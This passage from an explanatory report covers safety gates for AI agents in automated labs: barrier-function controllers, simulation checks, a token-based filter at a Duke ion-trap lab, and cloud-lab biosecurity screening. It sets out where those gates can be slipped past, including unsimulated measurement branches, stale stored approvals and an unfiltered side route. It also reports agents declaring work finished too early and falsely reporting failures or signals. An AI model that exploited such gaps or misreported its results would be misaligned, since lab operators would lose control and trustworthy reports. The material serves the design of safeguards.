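The term dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes, and u is the command. The function f(x) describes what happens without a command, such as a flask losing heat to the room, and g(x) describes how strongly the command affects the state.

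The barrier function h(x) measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A command is acceptable if

```
dh/dt ≥ −α(h)
```

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin, so the system may approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

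The controller then changes the agent's request as little as possible:

```
u* = the u in U that minimizes ‖u − u_AI‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)
```

U is the set of commands the hardware can carry out, u_AI is the agent's request, and u* is the command the controller sends. The expression ‖u − u_AI‖² is the squared distance between a possible command u and the request. If the request already meets the condition, the controller sends it unchanged. If there are several limits, each has its own barrier function, and the command must meet the condition for every one.

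Suppose a heated flask has a limit of 80 °C and stands in a room at 20 °C. Its temperature T follows

```
dT/dt = −0.01(T − 20) + 0.02u
```

where t is the time in minutes and u is the heater power from 0 to 100%. The first term is the heat lost to the room, and the second is the heat from the heater. The safety margin is h = 80 − T, and γ is 0.05 per minute. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so the condition becomes

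```
−0.01(T − 20) + 0.02u ≤ 0.05(80 − T)
```

which simplifies to u ≤ 190 − 2T. This gives the following limits when the agent asks for full power:

| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise, per minute | Power the controller sends |
|---|---|---|
| 45 °C | 1.75 °C | 100% |
| 60 °C | 1.00 °C | 70% |
| 75 °C | 0.25 °C | 40% |
| 80 °C | 0 °C | 30% |

At 75 °C, full power would raise the temperature by 1.45 °C a minute and take the flask past 80 °C in about three and a half minutes. The controller cuts the requested power to 40%, which allows a rise of 0.25 °C a minute. At 80 °C it sends 30%, just enough to replace the heat lost to the room. If an agent kept requesting full power all night, the flask would slowly approach 80 °C and stay there.

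The choice of γ is a compromise. If γ were 0.2, the heater could run at full power up to about 73 °C. The flask would warm up faster, but it would get much closer to the limit before the controller intervened.

### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee depends on the equation for the flask, which includes the heater and the room but no chemical reaction. Suppose a reaction starts to warm the flask by an extra 0.5 °C a minute. If the agent keeps requesting full power, the controller will reduce the power as the temperature rises, but the flask will still settle at 90 °C, ten degrees over the limit.

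At 80 °C the flask loses 0.6 °C a minute to the room, so a reaction that heats it faster than that will raise its temperature even with the heater off. The lab then has to cool the flask or add the ingredients more slowly. Many reactions also speed up as they get hotter, which can lead to a runaway. The framework's temperature example includes a term for reaction heat, but somebody has to know its value. For unfamiliar reactions, *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions until experiments provide better data.

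A faulty sensor also undermines the calculation. If the thermometer reads 5 °C too low and the agent keeps requesting full power, the flask will settle at 84 °C while the display shows 79 °C, and the log will show a run that stayed within its limit. If the probe slips out of the flask and measures the room, the controller will allow full power indefinitely, and this flask would heat toward 220 °C. *Safe-SDL* recommends requiring independent sensors to agree before safety-critical steps. A separate temperature cutout with its own probe would also help, because it would work even if the controller's reading were wrong.

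The equation also holds only if heating stops as soon as the power does, but a hot plate or an oil bath keeps heating for a while. Suppose a heavy bath kept delivering full heat for ten minutes after the controller began to reduce the power. With γ at 0.2, the flask would go from about 73 °C to 87 °C. With γ at 0.05, the controller would begin reducing the power at 45 °C, and the flask would reach only about 62 °C. Slow equipment therefore needs a small γ, a model that includes the delay, or both.

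Barrier functions can't enforce some rules because they need a margin that changes smoothly, and a rule such as "these two chemicals are incompatible" is either true or false. The controller can turn a heater down from 100% to 40%, but reducing the amount of one chemical by the same proportion doesn't make an incompatible pair acceptable. The lab has to check such rules before the step begins.

### Testing a step before running it

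A command can also be harmless now and cause trouble later. Adding a catalyst all at once may not change the temperature for several minutes, by which time it is too late to add it slowly. *Safe-SDL* handles such steps as transactions, an idea from databases, where a change either goes through completely or leaves the data as it was. The framework calls the procedure CRUTD, after its main phases:

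- Create: the agent requests a change, and the software logs the request and the agent's reasons.
- Read: the software locks the equipment so that no other program can use it, and records the current sensor readings.
- Undergo: a digital twin, which is a simulation kept up to date with sensor data, runs the whole step.
- Test: the safety kernel checks the simulated run against the operating limits, including the states it passes through on the way.
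- Do: the equipment carries out the step, and the software stops it if the readings differ too much from the prediction.

Afterwards the software confirms that the result matches the request and releases the equipment. If a step fails, someone has to acknowledge the failure and find its cause before the system can continue. This prevents automatic retries, which made the Bambu Lab outage worse.

In the framework's main illustration, an agent proposes injecting a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C, so the safety kernel rejects the request and suggests a slower addition. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the kernel approves it.

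A database can undo a failed transaction by restoring the old values, but a lab can't take a reagent back out of a flask. *Safe-SDL* lists three points at which a transaction can fail: the test, the execution, and the final check. Only the test comes before the physical step. After a later failure, "rollback" can only mean moving to some other safe state, for instance by stopping the addition of a reagent while continuing to stir and cool the flask. The lab's designers have to choose that state in advance for each step, because cutting all the power could also stop the stirrer and the cooling pump.

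### What Safe-SDL proves, and what others have tested

*Safe-SDL* relies on an existing mathematical result about barrier functions. If the model of the equipment is correct, the sensors report the true state, and the hardware can always carry out an acceptable command, a system that starts within its limits will stay within them. The framework does not prove that any particular lab meets these conditions.

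The paper also reports no measurements of its own. Its abstract mentions an evaluation against LabSafety Bench, but the paper only summarizes other researchers' results. Those results are a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but they don't show that these safeguards work. The paper calls the catalyst example a documented intervention but doesn't name the lab or give measured temperatures. CRUTD is a proposal, and the paper leaves results from practical use to later versions.

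A Google lab that handles liquids has a working simulation gate, as does a quantum physics lab discussed in the next section. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google system, VERID, which draws on *Safe-SDL*. VERID keeps a digital twin of the robot's workspace, including the position of every container and the volume in every well. It runs each block of commands on a copy of the twin, then checks the block again against the current state immediately before execution.

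In one project, an agent running on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips needed at least 72.0 mm, but the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move and the agent switched to seven tips. In the same project, a communication failure interrupted a run on the last of four dyes. The agent could resume from that point because the digital twin had recorded the completed steps.

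But the simulation missed physical effects that its designers had not modelled. In one experiment, the robot was supposed to halve the concentration of a dye at each step. The commands passed the gate, but the pipette tips drew from the bottom of the wells, where the dye had settled. As a result, about 70% of the dye carried over each time instead of 50%. The agent suspected poor mixing, and a person found the full explanation by watching a video of the wells. In another experiment, dye left on the inside of the tips added about 41% to some transfers. The agent found this fault itself by changing which tips were used for mixing.

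These errors were harmless because the experiments used only food colouring and water. With reactive chemicals, an extra 41% of one ingredient could release much more heat than the simulation predicted. Delley and colleagues say that VERID can also reject hazardous combinations of reagents, but the experiments with dye and water did not test this.

### Named commands in PUDA

*PUDA*, from July 2026, focuses more on what an agent can ask a machine to do. Its agents choose named commands but can't rewrite the driver code during an experiment. Each command does one clearly defined thing, such as dispensing a given volume. Before a command reaches a driver, the software checks that the command exists, that the agent has supplied every required input, and that each value has the right type and is within the permitted range.

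These checks would stop an invented command or a request for 150% power. A fixed range is weaker than a barrier function, though, because it doesn't depend on the machine's current state. A driver that accepts any power from 0 to 100% will accept 100% at 75 °C as well as at 25 °C. PUDA's developers acknowledge that it does not certify chemical safety or guarantee that every command is safe. They leave this to the drivers, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human approval, and list a simulator as future work.

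A lab could combine the two approaches by putting a barrier function inside a PUDA driver, where the agent could not change it during an experiment. PUDA does let coding agents revise drivers between runs, so the protection would depend partly on code review. If a reviewer approved a revised driver without noticing that its temperature limit had changed, every later experiment would lose that protection.

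PUDA's messaging system can also store commands and replay them later. This helps coordinate long experiments, but it could cause the same problem as the Bambu Lab outage. Each message has a timestamp, but the paper does not describe a rule for refusing old commands.

PUDA has run in several laboratories, for tasks such as handling samples, making materials and taking measurements of devices. Its developers do not report how many commands the checks rejected or whether any accidents occurred.

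### A thin accident record

Little public information exists about accidents in automated labs. *Safe-SDL* lists robot collisions, lapses in biological containment, mix-ups that brought incompatible materials together, and reactions that overheated under AI-recommended conditions. It doesn't give a laboratory, date or source for any of them, so readers can't tell how serious they were or which safeguards failed.

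The only incident the paper supports with references was a failed experiment that injured no one. An AI-directed synthesis made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the intended molecule. The lab identified products by mass, so the software recorded a success and went on to the next steps, which produced a complex mixture. The lab then added nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, which can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure. The same mistake could be dangerous if the next step used a reagent that reacted violently with the by-product.

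*Safe-SDL* proposes that labs record incidents per hour of operation, false alarms, and the time between detecting a hazard and responding to it. It also suggests an anonymous international reporting system like the one in aviation. Without such data, nobody can say whether automated labs are safer than ordinary ones, where people work closer to the chemicals and also make mistakes.

The framework would give a lab more autonomy after a period without incidents, typically hundreds of successful operations. This test is reasonable for frequent problems but weak for rare disasters. If a lab completed 300 operations without an incident, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its incident rate is below about 1 in 100. At a rate of 1 in 100, a lab that runs 50 operations a day would average one incident every two days.

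## Authorization tokens for an AI agent in a quantum physics lab

At Duke University, an AI agent writes new control code for an apparatus that is expensive and easy to damage. By contrast, GPT-5 never wrote machine commands at Ginkgo, and PUDA's agents can't rewrite driver code during an experiment. In June 2026, researchers at Duke and the University of Maryland published a system that puts a gate between the Duke agent and the hardware. The gate blocks any command that lacks an authorization token, which is a record that this particular command has approval.

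The lab has the same problem as a workshop whose agent writes G-code for a mill, even though the lab's apparatus makes no objects. In both cases, software has to decide whether a program that nobody has read may run.

### The ion trap and its controls

In the experiment, electric fields hold two charged particles in a vacuum chamber: a calcium ion and a molecular ion made of calcium, oxygen and hydrogen. Lasers slow them until they are almost still, change the calcium ion's quantum state, and make it glow so that a detector can read the state. The settings drift, so physicists have to keep recalibrating them.

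A control system called ARTIQ times the laser pulses and voltages to the nanosecond. Dozens of research groups use it, according to *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (Riesebos and Brown, 2022). ARTIQ programs are written in Python, a general-purpose language, which gives the agent much more freedom than a design file with fixed fields but also makes its work harder to check.

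The agent can't contact ARTIQ directly. Its tool calls go to a program called the safety filter, which forwards approved calls to an MCP server that submits them to ARTIQ. The filter runs on the lab's own computers and needs no outside service. As *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* emphasizes, no language model takes part in deciding whether to approve a call, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation from the agent has no effect on the decision.

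### How a script gets a token

The filter first checks the script against a list of forbidden constructs, such as commands that would act on the lab's computer instead of the experiment. This check lets through any harmful construct that isn't on the list. The researchers plan to replace it with an allowlist, which would sometimes reject a legitimate script for using an unfamiliar construct. When the hardware is expensive, that is usually better than letting a harmful script run.

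The script then runs in a simulator on a separate computer. Riesebos and Brown's simulator, originally built to test software, replaces the driver for each device with a simplified model. The script calls the same functions as usual, but the model records each requested change instead of making it. The simulator also skips the waiting time between operations. In tests on 14 common experiments, it ran on average 6.9 times faster than the hardware.

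The simulation lists everything the script would do to the hardware, including each signal's frequency and strength, each voltage and each on-off pulse. The filter compares every operation with limits the operator has set for that device. It can only accept or refuse, whereas a barrier function would reduce an excessive command to a safe level.

If every operation passes, the filter issues a single-use token for that exact call. The agent can't use the token for two calls at the same time, and the token no longer matches if the agent changes a number after the simulation. The printer server that prints from a copy of the checked file guards against the same kind of change.

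ARTIQ then runs the script, and the agent retrieves the results. The filter records every call and decision in an append-only log, so no one can change or delete old entries.

For each script that passes, the filter also stores a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the script's contents. If the agent later submits an identical script, the hashes match and the filter issues a new token without another simulation. This saves time in a lab that repeats the same calibrations every day, but a single-use token then doesn't prevent an action from happening twice. Repeating a laser scan is harmless, while a printer that received the same job twice could start printing over the finished part, as some printers did in the Bambu Lab outage.

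Other systems are stricter about repeated actions. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes one-use permits for software agents that send messages or delete files. If an agent regenerates an approved message, it needs a new permit, even if the text is identical. A failed call also uses up its permit, because the message may have gone out before the error. The same rule would suit a machine whose reply was lost, since it may already have carried out the command.

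Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues at MIT built a software gate for an AI agent that studies defects in diamond (*Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, 2026). The agent places jobs in a shared folder, and a separate computer controls the instruments. Fixed software checks each job against numerical ranges and safety rules, and refuses any new job while another is waiting or running. That last rule would stop a retry that arrived during the first run, but not one that arrived afterwards.

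### Three requests

A simplified example shows what the comparison with device limits does. A signal generator controls the frequency and brightness of a cooling laser. A datasheet from M-Labs (2022) gives an output range of 1 to 400 MHz for signal generator cards used with ARTIQ. The lab needs only a small part of that range, so suppose the operator permits 190 to 210 MHz, at up to 0.50 of full strength. The agent submits this script:

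```
cooling.set(200*MHz, amplitude=0.40)
cooling.on()
delay(20*us)
cooling.off()
```

The script turns the laser on for 20 millionths of a second. The simulated operations use a frequency of 200 MHz and a strength of 0.40, both within the limits, so the filter issues a token and the script runs.

Next, the agent tries to get a brighter beam by changing the strength to 0.80. The card could produce this signal, but the filter blocks the script because 0.80 is above the operator's limit. The agent can lower the value and resubmit the script. Even a permitted value such as 0.45 would require a new simulation, because the first approval covered only the original script.

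The third script switches on a heater that the operator never listed. The paper is inconsistent about whether the filter blocks this call. In its description of the filter, the filter blocks the call and refers it to the operator, who can add the heater with suitable limits or approve that one call. In its summary of the filter's limitations, however, unlisted devices are outside the filter's scope and commands to them pass. The two passages may refer to different kinds of device, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

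Before connecting real equipment, anyone adapting the design should test whether it refuses commands to a device that somebody forgot to list. Refusal by default matters most in this case because nobody will have set any limits for the device. pacsys' *MCP Server* documents a clearer rule for agents that work with a particle accelerator's control system. The agents can always read a device's value, but the server refuses every attempt to change a value until the operator has configured a policy.

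The Duke filter refuses a call when it can't complete a review. If the simulation computer is unreachable, for example, the filter blocks the call and refers it to a person.

### When a person issues the token

Some actions are too serious for automatic approval even when every number is within its limit, so an operator has to issue their tokens separately. If the agent switched off the trap's electric field, for example, the ions would escape and someone would have to load new ones. Restarting the control hardware or erasing its configuration could also interrupt the lab's work.

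A person also has to authorize the use of instruments that the simulator doesn't cover. In one experiment, the agent used a waveform generator to drive a magnetic coil. ARTIQ doesn't control the generator, so the filter had no simulated operations to check against its limits.

Unlike automatic tokens, human-issued tokens can permit a set number of uses. This helps with work like the coil experiment, in which the agent measured the magnetic field, adjusted the waveform and measured again. Otherwise, an operator would have to stay at the screen to approve every adjustment.

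The paper does not specify how much a reusable token covers. A token limited to identical calls would be of little use for a waveform that keeps changing, but if the token covered any waveform, it would not limit the voltage, so the generator or its amplifier would need its own limit. Even a small increase in the number of uses can matter. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, raising an agent's quota for sending a report preserved every legitimate workflow but also allowed a second send.

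Human-issued tokens remain valid from one session to the next. An operator can review and revoke them at any time. Revoking a token prevents further calls but can't undo one that has already run. If nobody reviews them, a token issued for one afternoon's work could still authorize an action weeks later, when the equipment is set up differently.

Labs differ in which of an agent's actions a person must approve. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes an agent at a particle accelerator that needed an operator's approval for every change to the control system. That gives people more control, but the agent can do little while they are away. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Stanford that raised a safety concern about leaking current while measuring a graphene device, then waited 11.4 hours for the operator's decision.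 The delay did no harm there, but a machine that may have to wait overnight for an answer needs a safe way to pause.

### Equipment the agent cannot use

The Duke lab withholds two hazardous devices from the agent. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a calcium ion to begin forming the molecular ion. The valve and its high-voltage line appear in the simulation, but the operator has marked both as forbidden, so any script that tries to use them fails the review.

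The other is an oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply that ARTIQ doesn't control, and the agent has no tool for operating the oven. The filter can't monitor the oven, so it couldn't block a command sent there by another route.

Leaving a device unconnected is stronger protection than the filter, because it works even if the filter has a bug or someone edits the wrong line of the configuration. But the agent must have no other way to reach the device. If it could log in to a computer connected to the oven's power supply, as Trailor's agent could log in to his printer's computer, leaving out the tool would offer little protection.

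Withholding equipment from the agent also limits how long it can work alone. When the trap loses its ions, a person has to reload them before the experiment can continue. A workshop would face the same choice when deciding whether to give an agent control of an automatic tool changer or a robot that loads metal stock. Without them, the agent can run only the job that a person has set up.

### What the agent achieved

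The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, built calibration programs at Duke in five stages. Each stage began with a short request and, where needed, some facts about the equipment, such as the laser's power and alignment. The agent wrote programs to cool the ions, find the right laser frequency, cool the ions further, switch the calcium ion between two states, and measure how long its quantum state lasted.

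The agent needed no advice in four of the five stages. In the second round of cooling, the operator told it to take more measurements and use a stricter test of whether the results fitted. The agent's first version of this cooling sequence took about 80 milliseconds. When the operator asked for a faster one, the agent switched to a different method that took 19 milliseconds and cooled the ions about as well.

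The coil experiment was harder. The magnetic field from mains electricity, which varies 60 times a second, disturbed the calcium ion so much that the measured signal collapsed after about 180 microseconds. The agent's waveform cancelled most of the disturbance and extended the signal to about 1.5 milliseconds. The lab got the same improvement without the coil by starting each measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, which suggests that the waveform did cancel the field.

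The agent needed repeated guidance. At first it adjusted only the strength and timing of the whole waveform. It kept refining these two settings after this had stopped helping, and several times it declared the work finished too early. The operator had to steer it toward correcting each frequency in the waveform separately. When the researchers later gave the same model the individual problems in fresh conversations, it solved them. They conclude that the model had the necessary knowledge but didn't recognize when to abandon an approach, perhaps because its long record of earlier attempts kept leading it back to the same approach. This explanation comes from a single series of experiments.

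Isogawa and colleagues saw something similar in one of three runs at MIT, where the agent needed human advice to consider that a calibration error might explain its data. They tested three models on the records from that run. GPT-5.4 suggested the error in 7 to 20 of 100 attempts and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16 to 55, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. So this weakness seems to be shrinking, and Anthropic has released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 since the Duke experiments.

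The newer models were also more likely to report signals that weren't there. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol was given only the data and the pulse sequence, and it wrongly reported a signal in 27% to 46% of measurements without one. When the models had to calculate the expected signal first, the error rate stayed below 4% for all three. A lab could add this step to its procedure instead of waiting for a better model.

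The Maryland test was much narrower. The system ran on the control hardware of a second ion-trap experiment, but no ions were providing measurements. The test showed that the filter and the MCP server could work with another lab's ARTIQ equipment, but it did not show that the agent could calibrate that equipment. QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary from the Maryland side, obscures this difference by describing both deployments as live trapped-ion experiments.

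The operating record is also short. Quartz (2026) reported the release of Opus 4.8 in late May, and the paper is dated 26 June, so the experiments probably took place within a few weeks. The researchers plan a long unattended run but have not reported one.

At a lab in Beijing, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) logged 877 tasks over 90 days for an agent that mostly ran established routines (*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor*). Separate software enforced the equipment's limits, including a cap on each movement of the mirrors that aim the lasers. When a required check failed, the agent stopped and asked a person.

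The researchers' experience is also a reason to reuse tested code where it exists. When the agent wrote its own analysis script, it sometimes reported that an experiment had failed because one attempt to fit a curve had failed. Its decisions became more consistent after the researchers made it use the lab's existing analysis program, which retries the fit from different starting points. A safety gate would not have caught the false failure reports, because the agent sent the hardware no out-of-range commands.

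### What the gate can miss

In adversarial tests with 1,932 scripts and about 250 other checks, the filter blocked every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit and approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. However, some requests outside its intended scope got through.

The filter can miss part of a program that changes course depending on a measurement. For example, a script might count the photons coming from an ion, then apply one laser pulse if the ion is bright and another if it is dark. The simulator always reports a count of zero, so it runs only the dark branch, and the filter could approve the script without checking the pulse for a bright ion.

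Simulating every branch quickly becomes impractical, because a script that branches on 20 measurements with two possible outcomes each has more than a million possible paths. The code check therefore rejects scripts in which it detects branching on measurement results, although it can't detect every form. The calibrations at Duke didn't need such branching, because their operations were fixed before the first measurement. The restriction would affect machine shops more, because a CNC program may probe the stock and use the result to decide where to cut. A simulation that assumed one position would check only one of the possible tool paths.

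Approvals can also remain in force after the limits they were based on have changed. Suppose the operator lowers the cooling laser's limit from 0.50 to 0.30 because a component is overheating. The script that runs at 0.40 already has a stored approval, and the filter doesn't recheck it against the new limit. The script can keep running until the operator cancels that approval by hand.

The researchers chose this arrangement because re-simulating every stored script after each change would take too long during routine tuning. A faster alternative would be to save the list of operations from each simulation and compare it with the new limits. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's memory of an approval must not replace an authorization record. The Duke filter keeps its own records, which is safer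 than trusting the agent's memory, but a genuine record can still be out of date.

The simulation's accuracy depends on its device models, which don't reproduce every advanced feature of the real drivers. Riesebos and Brown also note that their simulator can't reliably predict one common timing error, in which a program schedules an operation for a moment that has already passed. *Lowering the implementation barrier of neutral-atom quantum computing with agentic workflows* (2026) describes a different simulation, which fetches the quantum processor's latest noise measurements before each run. It does this to predict results accurately, but a safety gate could use live readings in the same way.

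The protection also applies only to commands that go through the filter. During the first deployment, the developers kept a separate route for running code without the filter, and they intend to close that route.

Finally, the gate doesn't check whether an experiment is sensible. A script can keep every device within its limits and still collect meaningless data or create a hazard that no single limit covers. For example, if several signals feed the same laser beam, each could be within its limit while their combined power is too high, unless the operator has also set a limit on the total. A similar gate on a mill could enforce a maximum spindle speed and keep the tool inside the machine's travel, but it would approve any program within those limits, including one that makes a dangerous object.

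## How cloud labs screen customers and experiments

A cloud lab runs experiments for strangers, so somebody has to find out who they are, what materials they want to use and what the work would produce. The Duke filter doesn't judge an experiment's purpose. That gap matters little when physicists run their own apparatus, but it matters more in a cloud lab. Governments have tightened the rules on synthetic DNA, most recently in November 2026, but those rules mostly cover the sale of DNA rather than the experiments a lab runs with it.

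### What a malicious customer could gain

A remote lab offers equipment, materials and consistent sample handling to people who would otherwise need money and years of training. In *Cloud labs and other new actors in the biotechnology ecosystem*, Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025) consider two kinds of customer who might use such a lab to develop chemical or biological weapons. A government could hide a weapons programme behind orders from a genuine university. A small group could manage with fewer skilled people and less equipment of its own.

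They also explain that a cloud lab's help would be limited. It could contribute to development and testing, but producing large amounts would probably attract attention, and turning a substance into a weapon is a separate, difficult problem. In 2025 customers also needed enough laboratory experience to define an experiment and see where it might fail. Customers now need less of that experience because AI agents can write protocols for Ginkgo's systems, but the other obstacles remain.

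The risk also depends on how many cloud labs outsiders can use. In April 2025 RAND, a US research organization, identified 15 cloud-lab organizations worldwide in *Documenting cloud labs and examining how remotely operated automated laboratories could enable bad actors*. Most appear to be internal platforms that outside scientists can't use. In early 2026 the main commercial services were Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo, and Strateos was moving from hosting experiments to installing its software at clients' sites.

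Getting started was also slow and expensive. Emerald's contracts reportedly began above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software for specifying experiments, so new customers usually had to work with the lab's staff to adapt a protocol, and the staff would ask what it was for. That effort is worthwhile mainly for experiments that a customer wants to repeat many times. Someone who needed a few unusual experiments would do better with a contract research organization, a company whose employees do laboratory work for clients. These companies are therefore arguably the larger worry.

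The argument is right about the market as it was, but it relies partly on inconvenience, which providers are working hard to remove, as Ginkgo's $39 runs show. As prices fall and conversations with customers get shorter, formal checks have to catch what curious employees used to notice. Contract laboratories need those checks too, because their technicians may notice something odd but also supply the manual skill that a malicious customer lacks.

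### Checking the customer

According to Brockmann and colleagues, a user opening an account at a cloud lab generally gives personal details, a company or university affiliation, and payment information. These details are easy to collect but take more work to verify, and the rules for buying DNA give some idea of how much.

The US government's 2024 screening framework, which has since been replaced, expected suppliers to investigate any customer whose order contained a worrying sequence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Compliance Table for Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* lists the tests. The customer had to belong to a legitimate institution, have a legitimate need for the material and raise no red flags. The institution had to exist legally and have a relevant purpose. The supplier also had to ask whether the customer would pass the order on to someone else and, if so,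 assess that person too.

A check like this stops someone who quickly invents a company. It does much less against an employee of a real laboratory who misuses the employer's account, or against a government that controls the university placing the order. The stated purpose is the weakest part of the check because the customer writes it.

Customer screening has had less attention than sequence screening. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) makes this criticism of Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian's recent proposal for enforceable standards. Alexanian replied by pointing to separate work that turns the official guidance into practical tools.

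### Checking the materials

Sequence screening compares the DNA in an order with sequences of concern, which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The software checks the order one short stretch at a time and looks for the closest known match to each. If the match comes from a regulated organism or toxin, the supplier investigates the customer and the purpose before deciding whether to fill the order. A match alone doesn't prove bad intent, since vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences.

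DNA sequences can be written as text, so software can quickly compare them with a list of harmful sequences, and every supplier can use the same list. This screening is weaker when a harmful sequence doesn't resemble anything on the list, which is the main worry about AI-designed proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that updated screening tools performed well in a test against AI-altered sequences, but it still calls for new approaches.

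Sequence screening also covers only DNA that somebody orders. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), points out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Cloud lab customers may send in their own samples, which may not match their labels. For chemicals, the nearest equivalent to sequence screening is a list of permitted reagents, like the one that restricted GPT-5 at Ginkgo.

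### Checking the whole protocol

A customer can pass the identity check, order only permitted materials and still be seeking a harmful result. The lab can detect this only by working out what all the steps would achieve together.

A customer might submit three jobs, a week apart. The first makes 100 variants of a material, the second measures one property of each variant, and the third makes more of the five that scored highest. Drug companies routinely order work like this, and no single job looks unusual. The danger depends on which property is measured. The customer may be developing a medicine if a high score means that the material sticks better to a tumour, but the lab is helping to make a weapon if it means that the material does more damage to healthy people.

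A reviewer can't tell the difference from the first job alone, but one who sees all three jobs and the customer's stated purpose can at least ask why that property matters. A protocol check therefore needs records of earlier jobs and somebody who understands the science. Even then, it would fail if the customer took the second job to a different lab or measured the property at home.

Protocol screening has no ready equivalent of the list of dangerous sequences. A lab could ban particular techniques, but most of the techniques that worry biosecurity experts also have ordinary uses. An AI model could read every protocol and pass the suspicious ones to a person. If a lab ran 10,000 jobs a year and the model flagged 2%, staff would have 200 to read, nearly all of them legitimate. That is manageable, provided flagged jobs lead to questions rather than automatic refusals.

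### What providers say and what outsiders can verify

Ginkgo's public descriptions of its cloud lab mostly cover what the robots can do. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that the service opened with certified protocols instead of fully custom experiments. A restricted catalogue makes misuse harder because it limits which steps a customer can combine. But Ginkgo presents certification as a sign that a protocol works, not as a review of who might misuse it.

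According to Senator Cotton's office, Ginkgo has also endorsed a Senate bill that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders, as have the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Ginkgo's endorsement isn't evidence of how many cloud-lab orders its staff examine or how often they turn one down.

Emerald's long contracts give its staff time to get to know each customer. Its platform also runs the cloud lab at Carnegie Mellon University, where customers may have a university's backing. These arrangements probably deter casual misuse, but they do not provide a record of screening, and a sales team that knows a customer well may never have asked what a particular experiment was for.

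Providers have a legitimate reason to disclose little about how they screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists "strategic ambiguity" among the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio's aims for 2030. This means that a malicious customer can't easily work out which supplier would let an order through. Publishing every screening rule would defeat that aim. But secrecy also protects a company that doesn't screen at all, so someone independent has to test providers' screening in private.

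The other aims for 2030 are for more than 80% of DNA suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. These targets suggest that the industry's screening still needs much improvement. Cloud labs could adopt similar targets, but testing the labs would require protocols that they ought to question, as well as sequences.

### What US law requires

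For most of its history, US nucleic acid screening was voluntary. Private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and the government issued its first guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left suppliers unsure what would follow. The advocacy group ARI (2026) was still campaigning for mandatory standards in January.

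The White House finally issued the replacement, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
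- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

NIST will also test suppliers and screening services with trial orders, whereas the old framework mostly relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

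The rules for benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, are stricter than before. The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This is similar to the Duke token system, except that the screener here examines what the machine would make. According to Gronvall, however, the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones.

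The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that companies will screen everybody anyway. Large suppliers seem likely to do so, since they would otherwise have to run two systems, but suppliers that compete on price seem much less likely to. Funding for enforcement is also uncertain, because NIST's duties depend on available money. Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer, still considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

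Under the 2024 framework, a cloud lab or contract laboratory that didn't sell synthetic DNA counted as a customer rather than a supplier. For federally funded purchases, it had to buy DNA from a supplier that followed the framework, but unlike a supplier, it had no duty to investigate its own customers. According to NTI's description, NSTM-6 also regulates purchases of DNA and synthesizers and doesn't require a laboratory to judge what an experiment would do.

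Screening can leave a gap even when the cloud lab and its DNA supplier both behave reasonably. When a cloud lab orders DNA for a customer's experiment, the supplier may approve the sale because the buyer is a well-known laboratory, and the lab may run the job because the DNA has passed screening. Unless the supplier asks who the end user is and the lab answers, nobody has considered the sequence and the customer together.

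### The bills in Congress

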